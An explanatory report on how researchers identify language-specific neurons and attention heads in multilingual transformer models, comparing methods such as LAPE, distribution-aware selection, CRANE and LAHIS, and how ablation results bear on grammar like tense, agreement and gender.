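# Language-specific neurons and components for grammar that other languages lack

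## Model components and the grammar that only some languages mark

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many languages with a single set of weights. Its design does not reserve one part of the network for Spanish and another for Chinese, but training can produce such parts. Researchers look for them by measuring which units become active on which language, and by switching units off to see what the model can no longer do.

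Researchers use the term "language-specific" in different senses. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, apply it to units that become active mostly on text in one or two languages, such as a detector of English text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, apply it to parts that do a grammatical job which one language requires and another does not, such as supplying the ending *-ed* to put an English verb into the past tense. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the model's parts, the ways of testing them, and the grammar itself.

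### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

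$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f$ is what its feed-forward network adds. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because every component acts on the stream by addition, we can ask what each one contributed.

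Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of their transformed states, and adds the result to the residual stream. When the model predicts the verb's form in "she speaks", a head might put much of its weight on "she" and carry over the information that the subject is third-person singular. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and "head 19.4" means head 4 in layer 19.

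The feed-forward network, by contrast, works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a non-linear activation function that holds most negative values at or near zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer between the two matrices, and the value it takes for a given token is its activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output as a sum over neurons:

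$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w_u$$

The activation $n_u$ changes from token to token, while the vector $w_u$, the neuron's row in the second matrix, stays fixed. Each neuron therefore responds to a pattern and changes the stream along one direction.

Llama-type models use a gated form. They compute two numbers per neuron from the incoming state, pass only the first through the activation function, and multiply the two:

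$$n_u = \mathrm{act}(x \cdot g_u)\,(x \cdot v_u)$$

where $g_u$ and $v_u$ are learned vectors. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as "activated" when the first factor exceeds zero. The second factor can have either sign, so an activated neuron in a Llama model may push the stream forwards or backwards along its vector, or hardly at all. By their count the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has roughly 352,000 neurons and the 70-billion version 2.29 million, far too many to examine one at a time.

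Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that converts a model's activations into a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations, called a feature, which researchers hope represents one concept. Rai and colleagues point out that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the model uses the feature.

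### Reading, removing and swapping components

The easiest way to study a component is to read its output as vocabulary. The "logit lens" multiplies an intermediate state, or the output of a single head, by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that score highest. If a head's list is *was, were, visited*, the head seems to favour past-tense forms. Rai and colleagues stress that such a reading is correlational and can fail in early layers. In BLOOM, a multilingual model often studied in this field, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. The lens can also miss which language a word belongs to, which matters here. Given a prompt asking for the English translation of *nourriture*, a model may well represent the word as French, but the lens is unlikely to show this because "French" is not the token the model is about to output.

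Ablation tests the causal claim by removing a component's contribution and running the rest of the model. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which may do damage only because the resulting state is unusual, not because anything useful was lost. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average over a set of inputs, which usually stays closer to the states that occurred in training. An average can still be unusual, though. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean lies in the empty middle. An average over English sentences also includes whatever the component adds to every English sentence, so mean ablation with that average can leave a constant signal for "English" in place and remove only what varies between sentences. Zero ablation removes both. Either method may also understate a component's importance because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, later components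 sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a run on a different input, whereas ablation deletes it. The two inputs are ideally a minimal pair, which differ only in the property under study. Rai and colleagues illustrate the method with GPT-2 and two sentences that differ only in having "key" or "keys", which should change the verb that follows. The researcher runs the model on both sentences, stores the activations, and then repeats one run with a single component's activation copied from the other. If the preference between the singular and plural verb shifts, that component carries some of the difference. Copying from the altered input into the original run tests whether the component is necessary, and copying the other way tests how far it suffices to restore the behaviour. The recommended measure is the difference between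 the logits of the two verb forms, because anything that raises both equally cancels out.

Path patching narrows the intervention to a chosen route, such as from one head to one later feed-forward layer, while everything off that route receives the old value. Researchers use such methods to identify circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out one task. One well-known small circuit uses two heads to continue repeated text. The first head stores, at each token, which token came before it. The second uses that information to locate the token that followed the current one last time, and raises the probability that it will follow again.

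Patching on a minimal pair also helps exclude components that merely signal the language. Both sentences are in the same language, so such a component has much the same output in both runs, and swapping it changes little. Patching therefore reveals components whose output differs between singular and plural, or present and past. It does not reveal a component that both sentences depend on equally, however important that component is.

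For damage to a language as a whole, the usual measure is perplexity. It starts from the log-likelihood loss, which is the average, over all tokens of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and higher perplexity is worse. Perplexity measures grammar poorly because it averages over all tokens. Suppose one token in fifty carries a certain ending, and an ablation cuts the model's probability for those tokens to a tenth of its previous value. The loss rises by about 0.046 and perplexity by less than 5 per cent, even though the model has almost lost the ending. A large rise could come from damage to spelling, vocabulary, grammar or the choice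 of language, and perplexity alone does not show which.

### Tense, agreement and gender

Inflection is a change in a word's form that carries grammatical information, as in *walk*, *walks* and *walked*. Linguists call this marking overt when the change is visible. Tense marking places an event in time. Agreement makes the form of one word depend on another. In many languages, the verb agrees with its subject in person (speaker, addressee or someone else) and number (singular or plural). Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and articles and adjectives have to match the class of their noun.

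The agreement examples below come from Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, who compare verb agreement across 29 languages.

| Category | Language | Forms | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | English | I walk, I walked | The verb takes *-ed* in the past |
| Tense | Chinese | 我走 for both | Nothing on the verb; a word such as 昨天 ("yesterday") gives the time |
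| Person | English | I speak, you speak, she speaks | Only the third-person singular takes *-s* |
| Person | Spanish | yo hablo, tú hablas, ella habla | Each person has its own ending |
| Person | Swedish | jag talar, du talar, hon talar | Nothing |
| Gender | French | un livre vert ("a green book"), une table verte ("a green table") | Article and adjective follow the noun's class |

A language can mark some grammatical features and not others. Swedish verbs do not change with the subject but do have a past tense (*talar*, *talade*). English verbs mark the subject's person in only one of six person and number combinations, so Gidi and colleagues place English between the 24 languages in their analysis with overt agreement and the four without it in the forms they tested (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish). A language can also express a meaning without marking it on the verb. Chinese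 has a suffix, 了, that commonly indicates a completed action, but a Chinese sentence can refer to yesterday without any change to the verb. A model may thus have good reason to represent past time in both English and Chinese, but a reason to produce a past-tense ending only in English.

These categories also require different computations from a network. For agreement, attention heads have to move information about the subject to the verb's position, and some component must then use it to produce the right ending. Gender agreement, which English adjectives lack, also depends on knowledge of vocabulary. Nothing about a table is feminine, so a model of French must have learned that the noun *table* is feminine and still have that information available when it reaches the adjective.

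### Two senses of "language-specific"

A component can be language-specific because it responds to which language the text is in. Researchers find these components by running text in several languages through the model and comparing activity, or by removing components and comparing the damage across languages. A component can also be language-specific because it does a job that only some languages require, which this report calls a grammar-specific component. Tang and colleagues start with the reasonable hypothesis that language-specific regions handle a language's "vocabulary, grammar, and idiomatic expressions". However, their selection procedure measures only how often a neuron is active on each language, and texts in two languages differ in many ways besides grammar.

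Script is the most conspicuous of the others. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected units by their activity on particular languages, then rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters and selected again. Hindi grammar is the same in either script, but in a small Llama model the two sets of units were nearly disjoint. For languages not normally written in Latin letters, the overlap (units in both sets as a share of units in either) was typically below 0.3. When the researchers instead shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, so those units evidently do not depend much on word order. The shuffling test is weaker evidence about inflection, because shuffled words keep their endings, and a neuron that responded to Spanish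 verb forms would still respond to them.

*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) searched for language-specific neurons in ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. Neurons identified as specific to Japanese dominated almost every layer. The model is very unlikely to have learned Japanese verb morphology, and the paper attributes the result to differences in script. Neurons can evidently be highly selective for a language even when the model has learned almost none of its grammar.

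A component that performs a grammatical operation is also not necessarily specific to one language, since it may perform that operation for every language that needs it. Gidi and colleagues find that languages with overt agreement rely on partly the same attention heads. A search for components active in only one or two languages would tend to miss a head used for Spanish, Finnish and Hindi, because such a head is specific to a grammatical operation rather than to a language.

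Some neurons may be specific both to a language and to grammar. Among the neurons tied to a language, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one whose description mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes. That description covers the text that activates the neuron, so it does not show how the neuron affects the output. The paper only suggests that such neurons may handle parts of language-specific processing, such as producing a certain part of speech. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) selects for grammar directly, defining "grammar neurons" as the 5 per cent in each module that respond most reliably to acceptable sentences over unacceptable ones. This test is more relevant to grammar than one based on language identity, but it also does not show how the neurons affect the output.

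Evidence for a grammar-specific component has to come from a contrast within one language. The experimenter changes only the subject or the time and finds a component whose output carries the difference. Removing that component should make the model get the verb's ending wrong while still choosing the right verb. The same removal should do little harm in a language without the marking, but this is hard to test because such a language has no pair of forms to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with Chinese, where the present and past of a verb are the same word, so they could not compute the usual score, which measures whether the model ranks the right form above the wrong one.

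## How neurons tied to one language are found

Researchers usually look for neurons tied to a language's identity by running text in several languages through a model, recording how each neuron behaves on each language, and selecting the neurons whose behaviour differs most. Which neurons they select depends heavily on what they record. Two of the methods described below select 4,587 and 2,972 neurons in the same Llama model for the same seven languages, but only 989 neurons are in both sets.

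### LAPE: how often a neuron fires

Many studies use language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They collected 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and ran them through the model. For each neuron $j$ and language $k$, they computed the share of tokens on which the neuron fires, meaning that its activation exceeds zero:

$$p_j^k = P(\text{activation of } j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

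Dividing each of these firing rates by the sum of the neuron's rates gives shares $\tilde p_j^k$ that add up to one. The LAPE score is the entropy of those shares:

$$\mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \log \tilde p_j^k$$

The score is zero when a neuron fires on one language only. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, when the neuron fires equally often on all of them. For three languages the maximum is about 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm). Three invented neurons show how the score behaves:

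| Neuron | Firing rate on English | On French | On Chinese | Shares | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.07, 0.86, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.07, 0.86, 0.07 | 0.51 |

Neuron A fires on 60 per cent of French tokens and rarely on tokens in other languages, so its score is low. Neuron B fires just as often on French, but almost as often on the other languages. Neuron C fires on only one French token in 83, yet it gets the same score as A because the division removes the overall level of activity. A neuron that fires so rarely can affect few of the model's predictions.

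Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron to be among the 1 per cent with the lowest scores, and they count it as specific to a language only if its firing rate on that language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this threshold is 0.515, which A passes and C does not.

Later papers vary the method. Both *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) use the 95th percentile twice, first to discard neurons that do not exceed it for any language and then to assign the remaining neurons to languages. The former keeps neurons with the lowest 5 per cent of scores, and the latter tries values from 1 to 5 per cent. A count of "LAPE neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without these settings.

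Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, build the level of activity into the score itself. They subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate:

$$\mathrm{score}_j = \mathrm{LAPE}_j - \lambda \max_k p_j^k$$

With $\lambda = 0.341$, the value their procedure gives for Llama 3.1 8B, neuron A's score drops to 0.30 while C's stays at 0.51, so the busy neuron now ranks ahead of the quiet one.

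LAPE can assign a neuron to more than one language. A neuron with firing rates of 0.02, 0.60 and 0.55 across three languages has a score of 0.77, well below the maximum, and its firing rates for two of the languages pass a threshold of 0.515. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, such a neuron counts as specific to each of them. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons. Their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, or about one and a half languages per neuron. English had only 836, while the other six each had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that the dominant language in the training data needs fewer neurons of its own.

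The threshold can also exclude neurons involved in grammar. A neuron that fired only where an English verb needs *-ed* would fire on a small percentage of English tokens, far below the 0.515 threshold, so LAPE would discard it however reliably it tracked the past tense. The neurons that remain are active on a large share of a language's tokens, which fits a neuron that detects the language much better than one that supplies a single ending.

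### Separating texts and changing a layer's output

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a classifier of a text's language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in each text. When French was the target language, for example, they sorted the 3,000 texts by a neuron's average activation and measured how close the French texts were to the top.

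Kojima and colleagues score each neuron by average precision. At each French text in the sorted list, they calculate the share of texts so far that are French, then average those shares. A neuron that ranks all 500 French texts first scores 1. A neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17, the proportion of the texts that are French, and one that ranks all the French texts last scores about 0.09. They select the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each language and also the 1,000 lowest, because they hypothesize that a neuron with unusually low values on French also carries information about French. When they set both groups to their typical values for a language, the BLOOM model wrote in that language in 92.7 per cent of cases on average. Setting only the top group gave 55.0 per cent and only the bottom group 59.5 per cent, so the low-scoring neurons seem to matter too.

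Unlike LAPE, this method uses the strength of an activation, but it always returns 2,000 neurons per language, so it cannot show how many a model has. Averaging over tokens also favours neurons that stay active throughout a text. The method that Kojima and colleagues adapted took the maximum over tokens, which would give more weight to a neuron that responds strongly to an occasional verb ending. They switched to the average because they wanted neurons that identify the language. They also count more components as neurons than LAPE, which examines only hidden units. Their total for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 is about 1.36 million, which matches the number of outputs of all the attention and feed-forward projections, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000.

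A method called PLND measures what a neuron does to its layer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron's importance for a document as the size of the change in the layer's output when they switch that neuron off. For a feed-forward neuron this is easy to compute, because removing neuron $u$ takes only its own term $n_u w_u$ out of the network's output at each token $t$. Over a whole document $c$ the change has size

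$$\mathrm{Imp}(u \mid c) = \lVert w_u \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t n_{u,t}^2}$$

A single run of the model thus gives the importance of every feed-forward neuron. Zhao and colleagues also score the rows and columns of the attention matrices. For the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, they approximate a neuron's importance by the change in the attention weights. They keep a neuron for a language if its importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language. A neuron that acts on only a few tokens can meet this criterion if such tokens occur in every document and its effect on them is large.

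The selected neurons make up about 0.13 per cent of the total. Switching them off in Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama 2, reduced the average summarisation score over four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. This shows that the selected neurons matter, but they may not be specific to one language, because the selection rule does not compare languages and would also pick out a neuron needed for every language. A separate experiment provides better evidence. Zhao and colleagues switched off neurons in the layers they associate with understanding the input, and reading comprehension dropped by 14 per cent in other languages while remaining stable in English.

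### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE records only whether an activation exceeds zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of values a neuron takes in each language. The activation function in Llama models lets small negative values through, so a neuron can have clearly different values on English and French without changing sign.

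The researchers sampled 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages and built a histogram of every neuron's activations per language. For each pair of languages $a$ and $b$, they computed the area that the neuron's two distributions, $f_a$ and $f_b$, have in common:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(a,b) = \int \min\{f_a(x), f_b(x)\}\,dx$$

This overlap coefficient is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. The next step divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other is as small as possible. This involves comparing every possible division, of which there are 63 with seven languages.

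Suppose a neuron's overlap is 0.20 for English and Chinese, 0.25 for English and Japanese, and 0.80 for Chinese and Japanese. The method separates English from the other two, because the largest overlap between the groups is then only 0.25. Separating Chinese or Japanese instead would make it 0.80. The method selects the neuron if this largest overlap is below a cut-off, which the researchers set at the lowest 1 per cent of values (about 0.40 in Llama 3.1 8B), and assigns it to the smaller group, here English. In that model, it found 2,972 neurons for single languages and 654 for groups of two or three.

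The selected neurons show four patterns. Some are positive only on the target language, and LAPE can detect these. Others are positive on every language but much stronger on one. They fire at a rate near 1 in every language, so their entropy is close to the maximum. A third group is negative on every language but at a different level in one. These neurons hardly ever fire, so the activity threshold excludes them. The rest are negative on the target language and positive on the other six. Their entropy is about 1.79 nats out of a possible 1.95, so LAPE treats them as general.

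English neurons mostly follow the last pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English and the distribution-aware method assigned 188. Of those 188, 70 per cent have a negative average activation on English text, and the mean across all of them is 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. This suggests another reason why Tang and colleagues found few English neurons, because a search for neurons that fire on English will miss those that distinguish it by being inactive. The label "English neuron" is also somewhat arbitrary, since many of these neurons could just as well be called detectors of non-English text. They are active on six languages and nearly inactive on English, and the method assigns them to English only because one language is a smaller group than six.

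### Relevance to the output

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object to LAPE because a neuron can fire on nearly every Vietnamese token and still have no effect on the model's predictions. They argue that a neuron should be called "language-specific" only if the model depends on it for that language. Their method starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the components that contributed and keeping the total constant. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text.

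Le and Li do not rank neurons by the size of this relevance, however. They look at how its values spread over many texts in a language and compute the kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close together and a few are extreme:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevance values $R$. The method normalises kurtosis within each layer and selects neurons whose normalised kurtosis is high for the target language relative to the others. It then sets the selected neurons to zero and measures how much this harms the model.

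Selecting neurons by kurtosis weakens the link to necessity, because the formula divides out the scale of a neuron's relevance, much as LAPE's normalisation divides out the firing rate. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, and so does a neuron with a relevance of only 0.001 on that one text. Conversely, a neuron with a large and steady relevance on every Vietnamese text could have a low kurtosis. Le and Li acknowledge that kurtosis only produces candidates and that the evidence for necessity has to come from the ablation.

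### Testing whether the damage is selective

The usual test of these methods is to ablate the neurons selected for one language and compare the damage across languages. Tang and colleagues did this by setting 1 per cent of the neurons or parameters to zero and measuring perplexity. Removing the neurons that LAPE selected for a language mainly harmed that language. When they computed the entropy from average activation values instead of firing rates, removing the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish. Two other selections showed no clear pattern by language. The first consisted of neurons that fire on more than 95 per cent of tokens. The second came from comparing copies of the model that had each been trained further in a single language, and consisted of parameters that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the rest.

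*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* turns the comparison into a number. Let $\mathcal{N}_A$ be the neurons assigned to a language or group $A$, and let $\Delta\mathrm{NLL}_k(\mathcal{N}_A)$ be the rise in the log-likelihood loss on language $k$ after intervening on them. Selectivity is the average rise on the target languages divided by the average rise on the others, each summed over all the sets under test:

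$$\mathrm{Sel} = \frac{\sum_A \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k \in A} \Delta\mathrm{NLL}_k(\mathcal{N}_A)}{\sum_A \frac{1}{|A^c|}\sum_{k' \notin A} \Delta\mathrm{NLL}_{k'}(\mathcal{N}_A)}$$

where $A^c$ contains the languages outside $A$. A value of 1 would mean that removing a language's neurons harms all languages equally.

In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE identified 4,587 neurons, with a mean selectivity of 22.8 on Wikipedia text. The revised LAPE score identified 1,814, with a mean of 126.0, and the distribution-aware method identified 2,972, with a mean of 273.7. Because the sets differ in size, the researchers also compared the damage to each target language per neuron removed. By that measure, removing the distribution-aware neurons did 4.9 times as much damage as removing LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a second collection of texts.

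These figures come from a particular kind of mean ablation. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, whereas Tang and colleagues had set it to zero. The paper reports both interventions, and the rise in loss on the target language (in nats per token) differs greatly between them:

| Target language | LAPE: neurons | Set to zero | Other languages' mean | Distribution-aware: neurons | Set to zero | Other languages' mean |
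|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.280 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Japanese | 871 | 1.724 | 2.169 | 247 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| French | 822 | 0.121 | 0.141 | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.066 | 0.075 | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.406 | 0.918 | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.239 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.419 | 0.605 |

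Mean ablation of the 188 neurons more than quadruples English perplexity, while zero ablation of the same neurons raises it by about 1 per cent. According to the paper, this is because the neurons' activations are already close to zero on English, so setting them to zero changes little, whereas mean ablation sets them to their average on the other languages, a value that English text would not normally produce.

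Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model can do without a neuron's contribution, while replacing the activation with another language's average tests the effect of a wrong value. For English, the results show that a wrong value can harm the model's predictions, but not that the model needs these neurons to predict English. The zero-ablation columns are better evidence of whether a component is necessary, and in them the advantage over LAPE is much smaller. The ratio of damage per neuron is about 2.4 with those columns, instead of 4.9. The average damage per language, without dividing by the number of neurons, is even slightly higher for LAPE (0.41 against 0.37).

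The comparison also assigns each neuron to only one language (the per-language counts add up to exactly 4,587), whereas the original LAPE by Tang and colleagues allows several. This difference probably matters most for Chinese and Japanese, which share many neurons.

As a control, the researchers moved randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the average loss by 0.013, equally on target and other languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The damage evidently depends on which neurons the researchers move, not just on how far they move them. It also extends beyond predicting individual tokens to a multiple-choice reading test, where mean ablation lowered accuracy on the target language by 4.94 percentage points with the distribution-aware neurons and by 2.75 with LAPE's. Accuracy on other languages barely changed.

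In a further experiment, the researchers selected neurons by the product of the two factors in a Llama neuron's activation, instead of by the first factor alone, which is the only one LAPE normally uses. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so counting positive values does little to distinguish languages. LAPE's selectivity dropped from 22.8 to 4.5, and that of the distribution-aware method dropped from 273.7 to 193.9.

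Le and Li use benchmark accuracy instead of loss. Their measure, LangSpec-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the drop in accuracy on the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop on any other language. Recall is the drop on the target language divided by the original score. LangSpec-F1 is therefore high only when the drop is large and concentrated in the target language.

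In the 7-billion version of Llama 2, zeroing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 0.372 to 0.223 and on an English knowledge test from 0.458 to 0.352. These drops give a precision of 0.58, a recall of 0.40 and a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47, whereas LAPE's Vietnamese neurons scored zero. CRANE finds neurons that matter more for these benchmarks than LAPE's do, but the damage is not very selective. Zeroing CRANE's English neurons lowered the English and Vietnamese scores by about a quarter each. After either ablation, the model scored near chance on the Vietnamese test, where guessing would yield 0.25.

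The method failed for Chinese. Disabling the neurons it selected harmed both English and Vietnamese more than Chinese, and random neurons had a higher LangSpec-F1 (0.153 against 0.078). The experiment covered three languages and one model family. It supports Le and Li's general point, that a neuron's activity does not show that it is necessary, more strongly than it supports their method for finding necessary neurons.

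### Neurons that several languages share

Chinese is also the exception in the distribution-aware results, because most of its neurons are shared with other languages. The method assigned 27 neurons to Chinese alone and 376 to groups that include Chinese, so a search restricted to neurons for one language would have missed 93.3 per cent of its Chinese neurons. More than half of the total, 232 neurons, belong to a group consisting of Chinese and Japanese. Mean ablation of that group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

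Tang and colleagues had seen the same connection using LAPE. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and removing one language's neurons harmed the other. They attribute this to the characters the two writing systems share. Removing French neurons likewise harmed Spanish. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports a strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay in a model for South-East Asian languages. It also reports overlaps among French, Italian and Portuguese, and between Haitian Creole and French. Zhao and colleagues also find more overlap within language families.

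Kojima and colleagues got quite different results. In a small multilingual model, no two languages shared more than 5 per cent of their 2,000 neurons. French and Chinese shared the most, with 93, while Chinese and Japanese shared 27. Scoring neurons by average precision probably explains much of this. If a neuron is equally active on Chinese and Japanese and low on everything else, texts in those two languages fill the top third of the list when texts are ranked by the neuron's activity, and it scores about 0.5 for either language. Neurons that respond to only one language score higher and take the available places. The small overlap therefore comes partly from the method and does not show that the model uses separate neurons for related languages.

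Languages that share neurons are not always related. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* finds an overlap among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are unrelated but all scarce in training data, and suggests that these neurons may be more general. In the Chinese-developed model Qwen3 4B, English shares a neuron group most often with Chinese, whereas other models group English with French and Spanish. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes this to the large role of Chinese in Qwen3 4B.

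Grammar is a poor explanation for the largest shared group, that of Japanese and Chinese. Japanese verbs have a past form that Chinese verbs lack, and the two languages also differ in basic word order. They do share characters and much of the vocabulary written with them, which fits Verma and colleagues' finding that LAPE units depend on the written form of a text. Even removing the diacritics from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of units. Romanised text also had almost no units in common with English, so the units do not simply detect the Latin alphabet. The neurons shared by French and Spanish are harder to interpret, because these languages have an alphabet, many similar words, verb agreement and grammatical gender in common. A neuron that fires on both could be responding to any of these, and neither its firing rate nor the rise in loss after its removal would show which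 one.

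## How attention heads tied to one language are found

A model has far fewer attention heads than neurons. Aya-23-8B, which the company Cohere trained for 23 languages, has 1,024 heads, so researchers could in principle remove each one in turn and see which languages suffer. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, define a head's importance for a language $c$ as the average rise in loss when they set the head's output to zero:

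$$\mathrm{Imp}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\mathcal{L}(x \mid h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_c$ is a collection of texts in the language, and a large positive value means the model predicts those texts worse without the head. Measuring this directly requires a separate run for each head. For ten languages, testing the intact model and removing each of the 1,024 heads in turn takes 10,250 runs, each over several hundred thousand tokens.

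### Removing heads one at a time

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, tested heads directly on a smaller scale by removing them one at a time from a compressed version of Aya-23-8B. To save time, he tested only the heads in roughly the last dozen layers. After each removal, the model answered the same 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and Hindi. GPT-3.5 marked the answers, about 384,000 in total, as right or wrong at a cost of about $150.

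Naufil sorts the heads into four types, according to whether removing them affects performance only in English, only in Hindi, in both languages or in neither. He suggests that the last type may serve languages he did not test, or act as backups that matter only when other heads are missing.

The evidence for these types is weak. Naufil lists 31 English-specific heads and only 12 that affect neither language, which leaves more than 300 classed as mattering for Hindi or for both. With 500 questions, one changed answer moves the score by 0.2 percentage points, and he reports no threshold for separating a real effect from noise. His examples suggest that some answers were easily changed. Removing any one of eight heads changed the correct answer "insoluble uranium compounds" to "soluble uranium compounds", and removing any one of five others corrected a mistake about a treaty. One of those five,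 head 21.1, is on his list of Hindi-specific heads, although the question was in English. Presumably the English score stayed the same because removing the head also made another answer wrong.

### LAHIS: estimating all heads at once

Liu and colleagues avoid the separate runs with a method they call Language Attention Head Importance Scores, or LAHIS. They multiply the output of each head $i$ by a number $m_i$, called a soft mask. At $m_i = 1$ the model works as usual, and at $m_i = 0$ the head is gone. A first-order Taylor expansion then estimates the effect of removal from the slope of the loss at $m_i = 1$:

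$$\mathcal{L}(m_i = 0) - \mathcal{L}(m_i = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i}$$

If the derivative of the loss with respect to a head's mask is −0.02, for instance, strengthening the head slightly would lower the loss, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.02. A forward pass computes the loss on a text, and one backward pass computes the derivatives for all 1,024 masks. One pass in each direction over a language's texts therefore replaces more than a thousand runs.

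The final score uses the size of this estimate, but counts only the texts on which the derivative is negative, meaning that the head helps:

$$\mathrm{LAHIS}_c(h_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_i} < 0\right)\right]$$

Texts on which the head does harm count as zero instead of lowering the score. Suppose one head has a derivative of −0.10 on every text, and another has −0.20 on half the texts and +0.20 on the rest. Both score 0.10, although removing the second should make no difference on average.

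The estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly as the mask goes from one to zero. If two heads supply the same information and either is enough, the slope can be close to zero for both, even though removing both would greatly increase the loss. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation for activation patching in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*. They multiply the gradient by the difference between a head's activations on two inputs, because exact patching would require a separate run for each head on each example.

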